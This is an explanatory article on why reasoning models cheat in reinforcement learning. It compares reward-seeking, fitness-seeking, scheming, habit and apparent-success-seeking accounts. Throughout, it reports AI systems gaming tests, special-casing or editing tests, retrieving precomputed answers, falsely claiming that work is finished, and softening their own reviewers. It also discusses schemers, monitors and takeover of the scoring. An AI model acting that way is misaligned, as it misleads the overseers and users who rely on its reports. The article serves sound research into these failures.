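# Why reasoning models cheat: reward-seeking, apparent-success-seeking and learned habits as rival explanations

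## How reasoning models are trained and what their misbehavior looks like

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a numerical score for each attempt determines how the model changes. This method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but it has also produced models that sometimes cheat. They write code that recognises a particular test and returns whatever value will pass it, find answer keys, and report unfinished work as finished.

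Researchers disagree about why reasoning models cheat. One account is that the models pursue the training score. A second is that they try to make the task look finished, and a third is that they seek the approval of whoever judges the work. A fourth is that they pursue none of these things and repeat tricks that were rewarded in training. The disagreement matters in practice because the accounts lead to different predictions about how the same model will behave in new situations.

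### From predicting text to earning rewards

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any document. It has also learned a lot about the world, including what people have written about how AI systems learn.

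The next stage is reinforcement learning. The standard form for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the score. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes how this works. The model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A verifier gives each correct solution a 1 and each incorrect one a 0, and the update then makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the rest less likely. The reward is the score that the training process assigns and uses to update the model. The grader is whatever produces the reward, and an episode is the stretch of actions that shares one reward, usually a single attempt.

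The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full public account of such a run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a pretrained model, sampled 16 attempts at each question, had a grader score them, and used the scores to update the model's parameters. They repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and showed the model no worked examples of good reasoning during this reinforcement stage. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

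How they move is the part that matters for everything later. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the basic policy-gradient formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $x$ is the task. The attempt is a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before token $t$. The model gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the gradient of the logarithm of that probability is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The average reward is $J(\theta)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tasks and attempts. Training moves the parameters slightly in the direction the formula gives, then samples new attempts.

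That leaves $A_t$, the advantage, which sets how hard to push and which way. In the simplest version it equals the reward $r(x,y)$ of the whole attempt, the same number for every token. DeepSeek's version compares each attempt with its siblings on the same question:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (DeepSeek's full objective also limits how far one batch can move the model.)

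Two features of this calculation recur throughout the debate. The first is that training reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, including the reasoning tokens, whether or not the token contributed to the success.

The other point is that the reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier, which the training process applies after the attempt is over. The model conditions only on $x$ and $y_{<t}$, so it need not perceive or represent the reward. Training pushes the average reward up, but this leaves open what, if anything, the trained model pursues. A model trained on text about reinforcement learning may well have a concept of reward and may reason about it, though the formula neither requires this nor rules it out.

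### Who or what does the grading

An automatic check is a program that compares a final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against a suite of tests. DeepSeek used both. Many tasks have no such check, so developers use a model judge. This can be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two responses is better, or a general language model that scores responses against a written rubric. Developers can also use human raters, either hired experts or ordinary users whose reactions serve as a signal.

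Each kind of grader can be fooled, though in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reward models proved easy to exploit in long training runs. DeepSeek therefore did not use them for reasoning tasks, and in a later stage that mixed in general conversation, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that no grader yet is practical at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to game. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user meant. Model judges cover more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert review does well on both faithfulness and resistance to gaming, but it cannot keep up with the volume.

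Tests can also be wrong, so that an agent that does the job properly fails them. The Qwen researchers, who build coding tasks from real changes to public software projects, found some tests that had nothing to do with the stated task and others that hard-coded a typo as the correct output.

### What the misbehavior looks like

The resulting misbehavior is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Some authors prefer "specification gaming", especially for models already in use. Both terms describe behavior without implying a motive. In its guidance on cheating in evaluations, the US standards agency NIST explicitly judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

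The best-known form of misbehavior is tampering with tests or special-casing them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes two such hacks that appeared while OpenAI was training a frontier model. In one, the agent's code quit the program before all the tests had run; in the other, it raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both spread to nearly every training environment before staff fixed the flaws that allowed them. Special-casing means adding a branch that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected output. It has to be distinguished from honest failure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used a model to label hacks and told it that an ordinary implementation does not count as one, even if it is wrong or incomplete. *EvilGenie*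 (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, holds back up to ten of each problem's tests without telling the agent, to help detect code that fits only the visible ones.

Some models also search for an existing answer instead of solving the problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write fast numerical code. The code it submitted searched the running program for the correct result, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. Other agents have looked up benchmark answers online or found the fix in a project's later history. Among the training attempts that the Qwen researchers reviewed, about 4% retrieved some artifact of the solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, against 60% overall. Overfitting to visible tests was more common, at 30% of attempts, but only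 52% of those passed, perhaps because agents resort to it on problems they are already failing.

The third form, claiming that unfinished work is done, is harder to count. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes months of heavy use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models skipped the awkward parts of large projects and then produced long, confident lists of accomplishments. When asked directly whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. This is one user's experience on unusually hard and hard-to-check tasks, but a controlled test found something similar. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a batch of files to process, one of which was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked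 only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In all four pairs, the later model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. This fits METR's point, in a footnote to its post, that a model earns no reward for its score in an outside evaluation, so any cheating there probably carries over from training.

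Recent models also misbehave in these ways. In June 2026 METR (2026) detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Sol's successor appears to misbehave less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and the news site Transformer reports that the model scored 0.0% on an OpenAI test designed to tempt it into cheating. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

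### Ten tests, one of them impossible

A hypothetical case makes the disagreement easier to see. A coding agent in training must write a function that squares a number, and it receives a reward of 1 if the function passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. Nine of the tests are correct, but the tenth wrongly checks that the function returns 5 when given 2. The instructions say that the written description takes precedence over the tests, so the agent cannot justify returning 5 by saying it followed instructions.

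The agent writes a correct function and sees nine tests pass and one fail. It adds a line that returns 5 whenever the input is 2, runs the tests again, and reports that the implementation is complete and all ten tests pass.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered a single expected value in the tests of existing coding problems, so that a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those drawn from short programming puzzles. On the software tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that treated the altered test as a special case, while Anthropic's mostly edited the test.

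Each of the four accounts has a ready explanation for the extra line:

- The agent expected the reward to depend on all ten tests, and added the line because it would raise the reward.
- The agent was after a task that looks done. Ten passes and a confident report look done; nine passes and an explanation do not.
- In earlier episodes, patching around a stubborn test was followed by reward, so a stubborn test now triggers patching. The agent has no further aim that the patch serves.
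- The agent expected whoever reviews the work, a person or another model, to think better of it with ten passes than with nine.

All four explanations fit this episode, because the test run is the source of the reward, the visible sign of completion, the trigger for the old habit and the thing a reviewer would look at. Repeating the observation would show how often the agent cheats, but not why. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to take the precomputed answer matched the user's intention, it said no ten times out of ten. That makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the four, since an agent of any of these kinds could know that the user would object.

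The training update is also the same whichever of the four explanations is true. Suppose 16 agents attempt the ten tests and only one cheats. It alone gets a reward, so its advantage is about +3.87, while the 15 honest attempts get −0.26 each. The update then pushes the model strongly toward every token the cheating agent wrote. Had nobody cheated, there would have been no push, so an exploit has to occur at least once before training can strengthen it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training favors, builds on the point that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the model led to the high-scoring behavior, and that several quite different things could have led to it.

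### What "motive" means here

In the essay, saying that a model seeks something means that it tends to choose actions it believes will lead to that thing. This is a description of the model's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. It leaves open whether any part of the network is structured like a desire and whether the model experiences anything.

A motive is a compact description that predicts choices in new situations. A complete list of an agent's past actions is accurate but doesn't predict what it will do next. A short description such as "it wants to do well" is also inadequate, because it fits almost any choice. The essay uses the word broadly enough to include a preference for closing every bracket one opens, so a learned habit would count as a motive too. Choosing among the four accounts therefore depends on whether the behavior adjusts to keep serving some aim when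 circumstances change, or is only triggered by a familiar context. One description need not cover everything a model does, since a model might pursue the score in coding tasks and act from habit elsewhere.

Suppose instead that the agent learns, before submitting, that its reward will come from a corrected set of tests the user never sees, while the user will see the original ten. An agent that pursues reward should delete the extra line, because it would lose the reward by returning 5, while an agent that wants the user to see a finished job should leave the line in.

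## The view that models pursue the training signal itself

The agent that deletes its extra line of code to keep its reward is what researchers call a reward-seeker. The idea that reinforcement learning would produce such models is older than reasoning models. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, is an early full statement of it. In its imaginary scenario, a company trains a model named Alex on a wide variety of tasks, with human raters supplying much of the reward.

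Cotra expects Alex to work out that it is a machine learning model in training, because its data and tasks contain so much evidence of this. It will then meet cases where telling the truth scores worse than saying what the raters believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding or softening any discovery that the earth goes round the sun. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", in which Alex makes its behavior look as good as possible to its developers and knowingly ignores their intent whenever it conflicts with reward. Honesty can at best tie with this strategy, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score better. Alex would still play the training game under more careful raters, though different behavior would score well.

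In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra adds that varied training favors reward-seeking. A model trained on a narrow set of tasks can get by on rules of thumb. If many episodes are unlike anything the model has met before, asking how to get the most reward works better than following those rules, and the advantage grows with the share of unfamiliar episodes. Cotra would count it as evidence against the view if researchers could repeatedly predict, in different domains, how a model will depart from what training rewards. For example, they would show that a pretrained model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. This standard puts most of the burden of proof on skeptics, who could fairly reply that not knowing how training departs from its incentives is a poor reason to assume that it doesn't.

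Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 work on scheming discussed the "reward-on-the-episode seeker", distinguished wanting reward for its own sake (terminal) from wanting it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification (instrumental). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model acts on its beliefs about the grader whenever a grader is present. They note that their usage is broader than in earlier work.

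### Kokotajlo's list of candidate goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists reward as one of six possible kinds of goal for Agent-3, an imagined system from the AI 2027 scenario that learns mostly through automatically scored tasks. Agent-3 might end up with the goals in its developers' written specification, the goals they actually intended, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue reward, or proxies that went along with reward during training, such as knowledge or resources. The last category covers everything else, including roles the model absorbed from science fiction.

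The main argument for reward is about what happens to the alternatives. If Agent-3 is trying to do anything else, it will sometimes score lower than a model obsessed with its score would have, and training will then push it toward the obsession. Kokotajlo lists several replies:

- Such conflicts may be absent from training, or so rare that a finite number of updates never has much effect.
- Some simpler goal might track reward perfectly in training and be easier to learn.
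- People also learn by reinforcement, and few of them are obsessed with their own reinforcement. The closest cases are drug addicts and thoroughgoing egoists.
- An alert safety team should catch a reward-seeker by genuinely rewarding something that the specification plainly forbids.
- Reward does not constrain what a model does outside training, so its behavior there depends on which goals the network finds easiest to learn.

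Three of the forecasters estimated the chance that each candidate on the list would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3. Several candidates could do so at once, so the estimates need not add up to 100%. For reward, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Thomas Larsen 5% and Eli Lifland 20%. For proxies, they gave 50%, 80% and 50% respectively. All three gave at least an 80% chance that the model would pursue one goal in some contexts and a different goal in others. These are guesses about a future system, but the tenfold spread on reward among people working from the same scenario suggests that the arguments alone do little to settle the question. An earlier version of the list, *What goals will AIs have?*, published in March 2025, named Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, two prominent alignment researchers, as possible champions of the reward hypothesis, with a question mark after each name.

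### How a motive can cause its own selection

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, combined these arguments into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The framework's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI model that affects its behavior, such as a circuit that makes a cleaning robot more likely to reach for trash when trash is in view. Motives are one kind of cognitive pattern.

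Patterns have more or less influence on behavior. As an illustration, the essay suggests removing a pattern from the model and measuring how much the model's choices change:

$$\text{influence in context } c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{removed}}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid c)$ gives the model's probabilities over actions in context $c$, and $\pi_{\text{removed}}$ gives those probabilities after the pattern is removed. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if removing the pattern doesn't change the probabilities.

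Reinforcement learning changes these influences according to the behavior that the patterns cause. Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a judge model. Simplified, the graph runs:

*actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences*

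The arrow out of reward represents the training update. Patterns that the update strengthens are more likely to still shape the model's behavior in deployment, when people use it.

To predict how a pattern will fare, one can work out which actions it favors and follow the arrows on the graph from there. For a motive, it is often quicker to find its goal on the graph and check whether pursuing that goal competently would also raise the reward. Suppose the agent with ten tests earns one point for each test it passes. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests earns nine points, while one that will also satisfy the mistaken test earns ten. The update favors the second agent, although the first has the motive its developers wanted.

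Training can also strengthen a motive that doesn't aim at anything that causes its selection. For example, an agent might want a high number in the training log, which only records the reward. Whether this motive survives depends on what the agent can do. If its best option is to pass more tests, the reward rises with the number, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log directly, the number rises but the reward doesn't, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

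Three kinds of motive can earn the maximum reward under the simple graph. Reward-seekers aim at reward, which is the graph's only route to influence. Schemers aim at a later goal, such as long-term power, and seek reward so that training will leave them in place to achieve it. A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, perhaps one to pass every test, including the wrong ones, and another to please the judge. If these drives are weighted correctly, a kludge earns as much reward as the other two. Some of them can also stay dormant, since a drive to satisfy mistaken tests has no effect when all the tests are correct. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that is motivated to reward hack when it writes code but behaves well in ordinary chat.

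All three would write the extra line that returns 5, but they would behave differently later. Mallen and Shlegeris expect reward-seekers to keep following whatever local pressures resemble training, and schemers to try to gain power. A kludge could do almost anything, including roughly what it did in training. The claim that training favors whatever scores highest supports all three equally well, so by itself it is not an argument for reward-seeking in particular.

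The graph is also consistent with a model whose motive never changed. Suppose an agent that wants to help its developers loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer. The update might make it want hard-coded answers, or it might make it falsely believe that the developers want them. An agent with that false belief would act much like a reward-seeker, but it should stop hard-coding if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this.

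### Why one general aim might beat many narrow ones

The case for a reward-seeker over a kludge resembles Cotra's point about variety. Suppose training moves to a new kind of task, and the model has no drive suited to it but knows which actions would score well. Attempts guided by a general concern with reward will tend to do better, so the update strengthens that concern. The next new environment strengthens it again, while a narrow drive is strengthened only on tasks where it applies.

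Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining. A grammar rule helps predict billions of sentences, while a memorized passage helps predict one, so training reinforces the rule far more, and larger models learn more general rules. A commenter on the essay replied that larger models also memorize a growing share of their training text word for word. The analogy therefore also gives some support to the idea that models learn kludges.

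The argument works only if training keeps producing unfamiliar incentives, which the essay concedes may not happen. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, say a single reward model and several test suites, then one motive for each kind would be enough to earn the maximum reward, and a general aim would have no advantage. The argument therefore depends heavily on how varied the rewards in large training runs are, which outsiders can't easily check. A toy model from March 2026 is an attempt to work out when the general aim should prevail.

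A general aim may also coexist with habits. Højmark and colleagues cite Vivek Hebbar's 2025 essay *How training-gamers might function (and win)* for the idea of a reward-seeker, and Mallen and Shlegeris draw on Hebbar for the point that a reward-seeker need not calculate its reward at every step. It can follow rules of thumb learned in training, provided that it knows when to override them. If it never overrode them, it would behave exactly like a model that had only habits, so the two accounts predict different behavior only when a familiar habit would lose reward and the model can tell.

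### What else pulls on the outcome

Several motives can earn the maximum reward, so something other than reward must determine which one a model acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences "implicit priors", by analogy with Bayesian statistics, where a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Here the evidence is how well a motive scores, and the prior is everything else that makes a network more or less likely to acquire that motive.

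Simplicity favors reward-seekers and schemers, because a single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to store than a kludge's long list of drives. Speed favors kludges most, because a habit fires without any reasoning about reward. It also favors reward-seekers over schemers, which have to reason from a distant goal back to the score. One reader asked whether speed belongs among the priors, since slow reasoning would presumably earn less reward. Mallen agreed that some speed pressures work through the reward but pointed out that the number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can take in a row, whatever the reward is.

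One argument for expecting schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead a model to play along in training. Another commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. A schemer that only ever collects reward in training also never uses the part of itself that would act differently, and that part may fade, leaving a reward-seeker.

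Even after reinforcement learning, current models seem to behave much as their pretrained versions would. Many probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up some hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. According to the essay, pretraining's influence will probably weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, though the intended motives might also start with an advantage, since developers work to make them salient to the model.

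These influences conflict, and nobody has good estimates of how strong they are. The framework helps identify what a given argument assumes. It also shows why reward-seeking is a serious candidate, but not that it is the most likely one.

### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

The simple graph leaves out the developers, who test a model before they release it and may retrain it if they dislike what they see. A model that openly pursues reward in such a test might never reach users. When this kind of selection matters, reward alone no longer determines which patterns survive, so a strict reward-seeker no longer perfectly fits what is being selected for.

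Mallen followed this up in January 2026 with Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. A fitness-seeker pursues its own influence in deployment, or something that closely causes that influence. The reward-seeker is one type of fitness-seeker, and Mallen argues that there is no special reason to expect training to produce this type rather than another. Mallen's types are idealized, and he expects real models to be messier.

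The classic reward-seeker seeks reward on the episode, meaning the number that the training update uses. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would use the bug even if the tests failed and the logged score was low. An episode can be just part of a conversation. If developers ask a model whether it cheated and reward the answer separately, the answer is its own episode, and a reward-seeker could gain reward by confessing to what it did a moment earlier.

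Another type seeks return on the action. Return is the total reward that follows a particular action, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives after action $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. In basic policy-gradient training, the return on an action determines how strongly the update reinforces it. If an attempt has three actions and earns 2 points after the first, none after the second and 1 after the third, the returns with $\gamma = 1$ are 3, 1 and 1. The third action gets no credit for the 2 points earned before it, so a model that pursues only the return on its current action would disregard them.

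Language models usually receive a single reward per attempt. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so return-seekers and reward-seekers behave identically. Details of training can make their behavior differ. For example, many training methods limit how far one update can change an action's probability, which can give different actions in the same attempt slightly different incentives. Mallen considers return-seekers less likely than reward-seekers to seize control of anything important, because a model can't accomplish much in one action. Mallen also finds return-seekers somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token.

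A deployment influence-seeker aims to be the pattern that controls the model's behavior after release, and it will give up reward to achieve this. This makes it resemble a schemer, but its aims extend only as far as the selection process, whereas a schemer may care about what happens decades later. It could arise from a schemer that has forgotten why it wanted to survive training.

A reward-seeker may have no reward to seek in ordinary use, unless developers keep training the model while people use it. Mallen also thinks a reward-seeker might act on the chance that it is still in training, however small that chance seems. Training could favor this behavior, because such a model would outscore one that made less effort whenever it wrongly concluded that training was over. The pressure could be weak, though, if models in training are never as confident of being in deployment as they later become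 in real use. METR remarks that models earn no reward for their scores in outside evaluations, but a reward-seeker that always acts as if it were in training would cheat in those evaluations too.

### Easy to notice, at least at first

Mallen thinks developers would probably notice that something was wrong with a reward-seeker before it became dangerous. A reward-seeker cares only about the current episode, so it has no reason to wait for a better moment to misbehave. It should accept a real offer of high reward for obvious misbehavior, even knowing that developers will then try to train the tendency away. Proposals for "honest tests" are based on this idea. It will also exploit flaws in the grader that better checks, kept out of training, can reveal. It might even make a reckless attempt to take over the scoring. If developers use one copy to monitor another, the monitor should report misconduct,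 because its reward depends on monitoring well.

Developers who noticed all this still wouldn't know they had a reward-seeker, since a schemer would also hack its tasks in training to avoid modification. Mallen thinks the greater danger is how developers respond. If they train against the warning signs, the model may just stop trusting the tests. Or training may replace it with an influence-seeker or a schemer, which has good reason to avoid notice. Their other options are to release a model they know is misaligned or to fall behind their competitors. Mallen expects competition to make both retraining and release tempting.

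Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a longer essay from May 2026, starts with the more immediate problem of work that is good only where someone can check it. Experiments and benchmarks quickly show whether a change has made a model more capable, but it is much harder to tell whether safety research is sound. A company that relied on fitness-seekers for both kinds of work might therefore speed up capability progress while collecting safety research that only looks convincing.

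The essay describes three further dangers:

- A single copy might take up some ambitious goal and spread it to others through shared memory.
- Outsiders might buy a fitness-seeker's cooperation, because what it wants is often cheap to provide.
- A sufficiently capable one might take control by force, as the surest way to secure its reward.

Developers can also offer a fitness-seeker most of what it seeks in return for good conduct, because its goals are easy to satisfy. Mallen considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers on the whole, partly because separate copies usually have no common goal. The worry about unsound research would apply to any model that works mainly to pass checks, even if it does not literally seek reward.

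### What the model leaves out

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recommended the behavioral selection essay to the forum's readers but objected that it ignores reflection, which Habryka expects to be one of the main forces shaping the motives of powerful AIs. A system that can think about its own goals may revise them, and the new goals need not resemble anything that training reinforced.

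Mallen accepts the point and allows that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motives. Redwood Research gives two reasons to think that fitness-seeking in particular would not survive reflection. First, a desire for reward in the current episode gives a model little reason to preserve that desire for the future, so any long-term goal mixed in with it has an advantage. Second, the concept of reward fits many situations poorly, and it is unclear what a reward-seeker would want once it had complete control over its own reward.

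The original essay also concedes that the order of events in training might matter more than its graph accounts for. A model that tries an exploit early and loses reward for it may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. If training builds up motives step by step like this, one can't predict them by asking which would score highest at the end. Alex Turner starts from a similar picture of training in arguing that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal.

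This second concession seems more damaging to the view as an explanation of the cheating that researchers see today. An agent that patches its squaring function does so within a single short attempt, so it has little opportunity to reconsider its goals. But whether it patches the function at all may depend on which exploits earlier versions of the model happened to try.

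## The view that models pursue the appearance of a finished task

An agent that adds a line of code to satisfy a mistaken test may be trying to make its work look finished rather than to get a high score. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research named this account apparent-success-seeking in April 2026. On this account, a model tries to appear to have performed well in many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt presents the idea as speculation and bases it mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

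He calls current models misaligned in a mundane sense. They oversell their work and play down its problems, and he would consider a human colleague who did the same pathologically dishonest. He doesn't think the models are sabotaging anything or have coherent goals of their own, but he rejects the belief, which he thinks is especially common at AI companies, that they genuinely try to do what they are supposed to do.

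### Excuses for stopping

Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the small research project of reproducing a published paper about language models and testing some variations. He told it that it was working alone and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its final message. The skipped parts were typically ones where it was more likely to fail and a simple program couldn't easily check the result.

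Greenblatt then tried to make the model finish its work. It often ignored written instructions to resist its bias toward stopping early. A checklist helped somewhat, and a second copy of the model acting as reviewer helped more. But when the reviewer pointed out missing work, the first copy would cite a lack of time, although it had no time limit, or describe the gap as future work. Greenblatt also let the model exit only after it wrote that it had gone through the entire checklist, and it sometimes wrote this when it wasn't true. He calls that statement clearly a lie, although he also says that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

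Part of this may come from the limit on how much text a model can work with at once, called its context window. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before the window filled up. If training cut off attempts that ran too long, or penalized length, the model could have learned to stop early. Opus 4.6 has a window five times larger, and Greenblatt thinks this is the main reason it left fewer tasks badly incomplete. Still, it tended to start cutting corners at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well before its limit of a million. The context limit also wouldn't explain why the models didn't mention what they had left out.

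### The refactoring that changed nothing

One of Greenblatt's cases shows most of the pattern. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a body of Python code to async, a style of programming that lets a program work on one job while another is waiting, and to let him interrupt the program at various points. The model first wrote a plan that listed the changes, included testing them, and made it fairly clear that the whole program should switch to async.

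The model then wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed, but the things Greenblatt tried himself didn't work. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model didn't mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had carried out the refactoring, it said it hadn't.

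He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything use async. It did some of this and again said nothing about the rest. He had to ask it several more times to check whether it had done everything.

Greenblatt suggests three reasons for the second failure, all related to the tests calling the old functions. Training may have punished the model for editing tests, since that is a common way to cheat. It may also have punished the model for failing tests. And moving the tests to the new functions would have made it more obvious if the new code didn't work. The first two reasons are learned aversions, and only the third involves how the work looks. The model may also have been partly unable to do the task, and Greenblatt describes the case as a mixture of alignment and capability problems.

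### Cheating that other models overlook

Greenblatt saw much more outright cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, though he had also moved on to tasks that seem to make cheating more likely. On some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic check, Opus 4.6 cheated in well over half of the runs. Cheating was especially common when a legitimate step was similar to a dishonest one. For example, someone building a software exploit may reasonably simulate part of the attack while working on another part, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. Greenblatt doesn't know how far the high rate would apply to other work.

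The cheating also misled other models. In one project, Greenblatt had several runs work on the same problem in parallel, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored high by blatantly cheating. The merging model didn't clearly point this out, so he wasted time having it combine and tune the approaches. When he finally asked, it immediately reported the cheating.

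Reviewing models do better, especially if they know what kind of cheating to look for, but even then a persuasive write-up sometimes fools them. Runs that cheat accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to progress. A working model that launches its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that lead to a softer review. Greenblatt tentatively thinks this comes from a general learned tendency to play down problems.

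He is less sure how to interpret cases that involved no cheating. He once had models build a set of questions that should have taken several steps to answer, but each question gave away the result of an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed a tidy sample without comment, but it named the problem at once when he asked whether there were any issues. The model may have been trying to keep the work looking good, or it may not have been looking for flaws until someone asked.

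Greenblatt often runs groups of agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. He also admits that he is guessing a good deal about what the models are doing.

### How grading could teach this

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. If a failed attempt is easier for the grader to detect than a missing one, a model gets more reward for skipping the hard part than for trying it and failing.

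Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a large project and a judge scores each one out of 10. In eight attempts, the model tries the hardest part, fails and admits it, and the judge gives each a 6. In the other eight, it skips that part and ends with a neat list of achievements, and the judge gives each an 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so under DeepSeek's formula the candid attempts get an advantage of −1 and the evasive ones +1. The update then makes every token of the evasive attempts more likely, including the claim that the project is complete. An attempt that solved the hardest part might have scored a 10, but if the model almost never solves it, training has few such attempts to reinforce.

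The same reasoning could explain why, as Greenblatt noticed, the models tend not to run the completed program from start to finish and instead run narrow tests that are very likely to pass. If failed tests usually coincided with low reward, a model could learn to avoid tests that might fail while still appearing to test thoroughly.

Other users have told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He suspects that Opus has had more training on tasks that are difficult to grade, which would have given it better judgment on such work and more practice at misleading its graders. The users' comparison fits his explanation, but it is secondhand, and outsiders can't see what either company trains its models on.

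He thinks that fixing the grading might not fix the models. A model could still learn to pursue the appearance of a finished task from training environments whose structure rewards it, then carry that tendency into ordinary use.

### Partly an account of habits

Greenblatt attributes a large share of apparent-success-seeking, and perhaps most of it, to a kludge of motives that did well in training, though the name suggests a single goal. He describes "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, for example that a missing feature can be left for future work. He doesn't think the model is usually working out how to impress anyone.

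This makes Greenblatt's view partly a habit account. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist goes further and interprets the same behavior as reflex, while the researcher Steven Byrnes links it to training with model judges. Greenblatt's view differs from a pure habit account because he claims the drives have a fairly general direction, so a model in an unfamiliar situation should still tend to find a way to make its work look better.

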